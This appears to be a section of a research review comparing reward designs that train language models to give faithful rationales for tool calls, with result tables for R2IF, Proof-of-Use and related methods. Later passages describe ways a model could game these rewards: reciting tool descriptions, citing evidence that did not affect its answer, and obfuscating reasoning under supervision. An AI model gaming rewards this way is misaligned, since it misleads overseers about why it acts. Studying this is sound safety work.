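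The second, *R*_text, compares the rationale with notes that a language model wrote in advance. That model saw the request, the tool's description and the correct call. For each argument, it copied any required format from the description and described how the user's words had to change. For `location`, the notes might give the format as "City, State" and the change as adding "CA" to "San Francisco". Each argument then gets this score:

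$$r = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{change}} + r_{\text{value}})$$

The first two terms measure how similar in meaning the rationale's passage on that argument is to the notes, and a similarity below a set threshold counts as zero. The third term is 1 if the argument appears in the call, whether or not the rationale states its value. The program scores only calls that match the reference exactly, so the third term gives every correct call the same credit. For requests that no tool fits, the program compares the rationale with a prepared explanation of why none fits.

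The table shows four attempts at the San Francisco request. The assumed similarities are 0.8 for the formats and 0.7 for the changes in the detailed rationale, and 0 for both in the other rationale.

| Rationale | Call | 3 × binary | Help | Text | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Correct | 3 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 4.43 | 1.27 |
| Names the tool only | Correct | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
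| Detailed | State missing | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.81 |
| Names the tool only | State missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |

The binary reward alone would give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. R2IF scores the detailed rationale higher in both pairs, even when the call that follows is wrong. The drone example, where a correct plan preceded faulty calls, could earn some credit in the same way.

The added rewards have more influence once the model has mastered a request. If all four attempts contain the correct call, they earn the same binary reward, and their advantages depend entirely on the rationales. Late in training, much of the training signal therefore comes from the rationales, so any flaw in how the program scores them matters more.

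### Results of R2IF

The next table compares R2IF with whichever of the binary and graded rewards scored higher in the same tests.

| Model | BFCL: better of binary and graded | BFCL: R2IF | ACEBench: better of binary and graded | ACEBench: R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.72 | 54.39 | 55.43 | 57.73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.74 | 57.71 | 61.83 | 62.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.57 | 72.14 | 76.27 | 77.17 |
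| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.26 | 72.21 | 69.83 | 72.90 |

Only Llama-3.2-3B gains much from R2IF on BFCL. It scored 64.26% with the binary reward and 66.26% with the graded one, and R2IF improves on these by 8 and 6 points respectively. Most of the gain over the graded reward comes from live requests, where accuracy rose from 45.00% to 56.23%. Accuracy on non-live requests rose by only 1.3 points. Live requests come from users and more often leave something for the model to work out, so a better rationale should help most there. Qwen2.5-7B gains only 0.57 points over the graded reward, which is too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

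R2IF also produced the most useful rationales. With it, Llama's rationales averaged 0.05 for usefulness on BFCL, compared with −0.12 under the binary reward and −0.18 under the graded one. Qwen2.5-3B's averaged 0.02. But requests that no tool fits raise these averages. On non-live requests, Llama's rationales still scored −0.05 and Qwen's −0.11, and on ACEBench every model's overall score stayed negative. The test uses the same student and formula as the training reward. Testing with a different student would show whether the rationales had become more useful in general or only to this one.

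The eight human raters gave Llama's R2IF rationales 4.78 for faithfulness, compared with 2.65 for those from the graded reward. The R2IF rationales were longer, averaging 163 tokens instead of 92, and spelled out more steps, which makes them easier to follow but not necessarily more faithful.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed them one at a time. The table gives BFCL scores.

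| Version | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full R2IF | 72.21 | 72.14 |
| Without the text reward | 69.26 | 71.99 |
| Without the help reward | 68.35 | 71.84 |
| Without SFT first | 66.00 | 68.91 |

Removing the SFT stage lowered scores the most, leaving both models below their scores with the graded reward alone. The comparison leaves out SFT followed by the binary reward without either addition. If the losses from removing each addition simply add up, that version would score about 65.4% with Llama and 71.7% with Qwen2.5-7B. By that estimate, the rationale rewards add nearly 7 points for Llama and half a point for Qwen, but only for models already trained on written examples.

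The gains also depend on which reward the rationale rewards are added to. Adding them to the graded reward raised Llama's BFCL score only from 66.26% to 66.73%, but raised its ACEBench score from 64.23% to 72.50%. Qwen2.5-3B instead gained 5.7 points on BFCL and nothing on ACEBench. The help reward adds only modest computation, making each training step 11% slower for Llama and 3% slower for Qwen2.5-7B.

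### Rewarding the use of evidence

R2IF deals with the step from the rationale to the call. Proof-of-Use, a method from Ma and colleagues, deals with what happens after the call, where tool-call hacking occurs. It trains a search agent to begin its reasoning after each tool call by stating, yes or no, whether the results were helpful. If they were, the agent cites the passages it used, using identifiers that the software gives to every returned passage.

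Three rewards build on this format. The first, for citations, gives each step 1 if the tags are well formed, the verdict and the citations agree, and every cited passage exists, and −1 otherwise. The program averages these scores over the steps.

The second reward tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent answered "yes", the program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic and recomputes the probability of "yes". A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns the agent 0.7, and no change earns it nothing. If the agent answered "no", the program inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the reward increases with the rise in the probability of "yes". To save computation, the main experiments test one step per rollout.

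The third reward is for the answer. It combines two scores from a language model judge, one for whether the cited passages support the answer and one for whether the answer is correct.

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar{c})\big)$$

Here *c̄* is a running average of the agent's accuracy, σ is the logistic function, τ is the accuracy at which the two scores have equal weight, and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. When accuracy is low, this reward depends mostly on whether the agent's evidence supports its answer. As accuracy improves, the weight shifts to correctness. The final reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

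The table gives the percentage of answers that a model judged correct. All three agents use Qwen2.5-7B and had access to the same kinds of tools. "Format and answer" is DeepResearcher, which Ma and colleagues retrained with the larger tool set.

| Question set | SFT only | Format and answer | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.5 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2Wiki | 41.9 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 56.0 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
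| TriviaQA | 60.6 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 12.4 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 35.2 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 41.4 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

Proof-of-Use scores 26 points higher on average than the SFT version. The SFT version learned from GPT-5's traces in the Proof-of-Use format, so copying well-cited reasoning was not enough. But this gap combines the effect of the new rewards with that of reinforcement learning itself. Proof-of-Use leads DeepResearcher, which also uses reinforcement learning, by an average of 7 points. This comparison better isolates the effect of the new rewards, but not completely, because Proof-of-Use starts from the GPT-5 traces and DeepResearcher learns by reinforcement alone.

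Proof-of-Use's lead also depends on how answers are scored. It trains partly on a model's judgment of correctness, which may favor it when a model also judges the test. When answers are scored by word overlap with the reference answers, its average lead over the retrained DeepResearcher shrinks to about 4.6 points.

Without the support reward, training was unstable and often collapsed in later stages. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. Adding a tool that was no use for the task also lowered the agent's score less than that of DeepResearcher's original two-tool version. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the agent fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while DeepResearcher fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

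When a tool returned only the word "content", DeepResearcher treated it as a real result. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the same output as unhelpful and tried another tool, as intended, though the test closely resembles the corrupted evidence used to train the agent.

### A separate score for each call

A third approach gives finer feedback on the calls and none on the rationale. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* does this with its scoring model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on 10,000 attempts labeled with DeepSeek-R1's judgments of each call's necessity and quality. The model reads an attempt up to the end of a tool's output and gives the call a score between 0 and 1.

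Reinforcement learning then combines these scores with the reward for the final answer. Each call's discounted score also counts toward the tokens before it, so the reasoning that led to a good call is partly rewarded too. The table gives average accuracy with GRPO.

| Task and model | Final answer only | With call scores |
|---|---|---|
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.33 | 43.49 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.90 | 48.62 |
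| Mathematics with code, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.18 | 45.42 |
| Mathematics with code, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.19 | 53.70 |

With PPO, the gains were between 1.6 and 2.2 points. Each improvement is small, but finding one in all eight comparisons is fairly convincing. Both judgments were needed, because rewarding quality alone led to too many searches and the lowest accuracy, while rewarding necessity alone reduced searches but could make each one worse.

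The study aimed to stop training from penalizing correct calls when the final answer is wrong, but its settings suggest it only partly succeeded. Under GRPO, the call scores have a weight of 0.01. If a wrong final answer contributes −1 to the advantage and a good call contributes 0.01, training still discourages the call. The call scores probably matter most in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, because the final answer then contributes nothing to the advantage.

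The method also doesn't reward a rationale for explaining the call. But the scoring model reads the rationale, so a confident explanation might raise the score of an unnecessary search. The study doesn't test for this.

### Earning the rewards with words alone

A model can earn much of R2IF's text reward by repeating the tool's description. The notes copy each format from the description word for word, and the description is already in the model's prompt. If the model that writes "fahrenheit" out of habit adds that the unit should be "whichever is customary at the location", its text matches the notes and its San Francisco call is correct, so it earns the credit. It still chooses the unit out of habit, but the rationale makes this harder to detect. A similarity score may also fail to distinguish applying a rule from merely mentioning it.

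Rewarding similarity to the notes also reintroduces imitation. The model that wrote them already had the correct call, so they are post-hoc rationales like the ones some developers use for SFT. For the Palo Alto request with the unexplained Celsius, the notes would have to justify Celsius, and training would reward a student for giving a similar justification. The similarity score doesn't require the same words, as SFT does, but it favors the same explanation. The other two methods also depend on a teacher, since Ma and colleagues start from a stronger model's traces and the tool-call reward study uses a stronger model's labels.

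The help reward is harder to earn with a recital, because the student has to make the right call. But the simplest way to help the student is to give it the finished arguments to copy from the rationale, which doesn't explain why the model chose them. Yu and colleagues avoid this in their sufficiency measure by deleting the answer first. Cheng and colleagues don't describe such a step, and it would be awkward to add because their prompt asks the model to work out each value in the rationale.

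An agent can also cite results that didn't affect its answer. Suppose a Proof-of-Use agent settles on "Sydney" before it reads the two temperatures. It can still call both results helpful and cite them. When the program replaces them with text about something else, the agent can detect the change of topic and withdraw its "yes". Its answer agrees with the real temperatures, so the judge rates it supported and correct. The agent earns all three rewards, although swapping the two temperatures wouldn't change its answer. The corruption test shows that the agent's verdict depends on the topic of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the content.

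*Beyond Correctness* (2025) distinguishes three links in a search agent's work: from its reasoning to the next query, from the results to the reasoning that follows, and from that reasoning to the answer. Proof-of-Use focuses mostly on the results and the answer, and does not reward a query for following from the reasoning before it. *Beyond Correctness* defines each link by whether one piece of text follows from another, so even if all three were rewarded, a model could earn the reward just by writing consistent text.

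As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, supervising a model's reasoning can lead it to obfuscate, which makes the text less informative about misbehavior.

One alternative is to leave the reasoning out of the reward and check it when the model is in use. Yuan and colleagues have an agent write several lines of reasoning, look for unsupported steps and repair only those before it acts. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA from 38.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 43.7%, though a debate between several copies of the model reached 43.1%. Because the model isn't trained to pass the check, its first draft should stay as informative as before. A developer would have to save that draft, since the repaired version may no longer contain the fault.

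### Rewards that change something first

Some rewards are harder to earn with words alone, which is the best reply to these objections. A program can change the reasoning or the request, test how the model behaves, and base the reward on the result, so the model has to act in line with its text to score well.

Yu and colleagues tried this on puzzles. In some runs, they cut the reasoning short at every tenth of its length and rewarded the model more if the probability of its answer changed along the way. In others, they rewarded sufficiency. Each reward raised its own measure and generally the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. The rise in the other measure is more reassuring because the model wasn't being trained on it. The model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team scored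 it again after deleting paraphrases of the question, and sufficiency had still improved. But where the starting model almost never solved a puzzle, the extra rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy, since they carry no information about how to solve it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes a similar reward. A program drops a random step from the reasoning, and the model is rewarded if its answer changes and penalized if it doesn't. The paper reports that after training with this reward, the reward was 2.4 to 2.7 times less negative than after training on correctness alone, which shows that the model improved on the test it was trained for. The reward could also discourage a model from checking its work, because if it does a calculation twice, dropping one of the two may not change the answer.

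Mendi and Bent tried such a reward on the choice between speaking up and staying silent, the closest test to a decision about calling a tool, and it failed. A correct decision earned 1, plus a bonus of 0.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. The bonus was meant to make decisions depend more on the reasoning, but it didn't. The model's decision score was 0.549, compared with 0.520 after training with a reward for correct decisions alone and 0.536 before training, but these gaps are smaller than the differences between repeated runs.

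The likely cause is that interrupting this model's reasoning makes it speak, whatever the reasoning contains. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than cutting it did. A model that correctly stays silent can therefore earn the bonus by writing almost any reasoning. Mendi and Bent recommend comparing against filler, so that the bonus depends only on the content of the reasoning, but they haven't trained a model with that version of the reward.

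Rewards based only on editing the reasoning also fail to detect a model that writes "fahrenheit" in its reasoning whatever the request, then copies it into the call. Detecting this requires changing the request.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards faithful reasoning on multiple-choice questions. A second model, the simulator, reads the task model's reasoning on one version of a question and predicts the task model's answer to another version. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. In the weather example, the simulator would read the San Francisco rationale and predict the call for Sydney. If the rationale cited local custom, the simulator would predict celsius and be wrong, because the model would choose fahrenheit again. If the rationale were "Unit: fahrenheit, as in nearly every example", the simulator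 would predict correctly. The method would therefore reward the second rationale, which is honest, though most readers would think it poor. It wouldn't penalize the habit of choosing fahrenheit, so the reward for correct calls would have to correct that.

In most of the tests, the two versions of a question differed by a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors one answer. With models of up to 235 billion parameters, training raised the simulator's accuracy at detecting the cue's influence by 35 points. The gain was only 2 points for more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different material. Training on cues that favored an answer also didn't carry over to cues that argued against one.

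Hase and Potts found a more efficient way to get these gains than reinforcement learning alone. When reasoning misled the simulator, they had the task model rewrite it to mention the cue's influence, kept the rewrites that worked, and trained on them. This was five times as efficient and generalized better. It is a form of imitation, but the model imitates a corrected account of its own behavior instead of a teacher's account of another model's behavior.

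Hase and Potts didn't test function calls. To test them, a developer would need pairs of requests that differ in whatever is presented as important in the rationale, such as the city. The weak transfer between types of cue suggests that training on pairs that differ by city might make rationales more honest about units but not about anything else.
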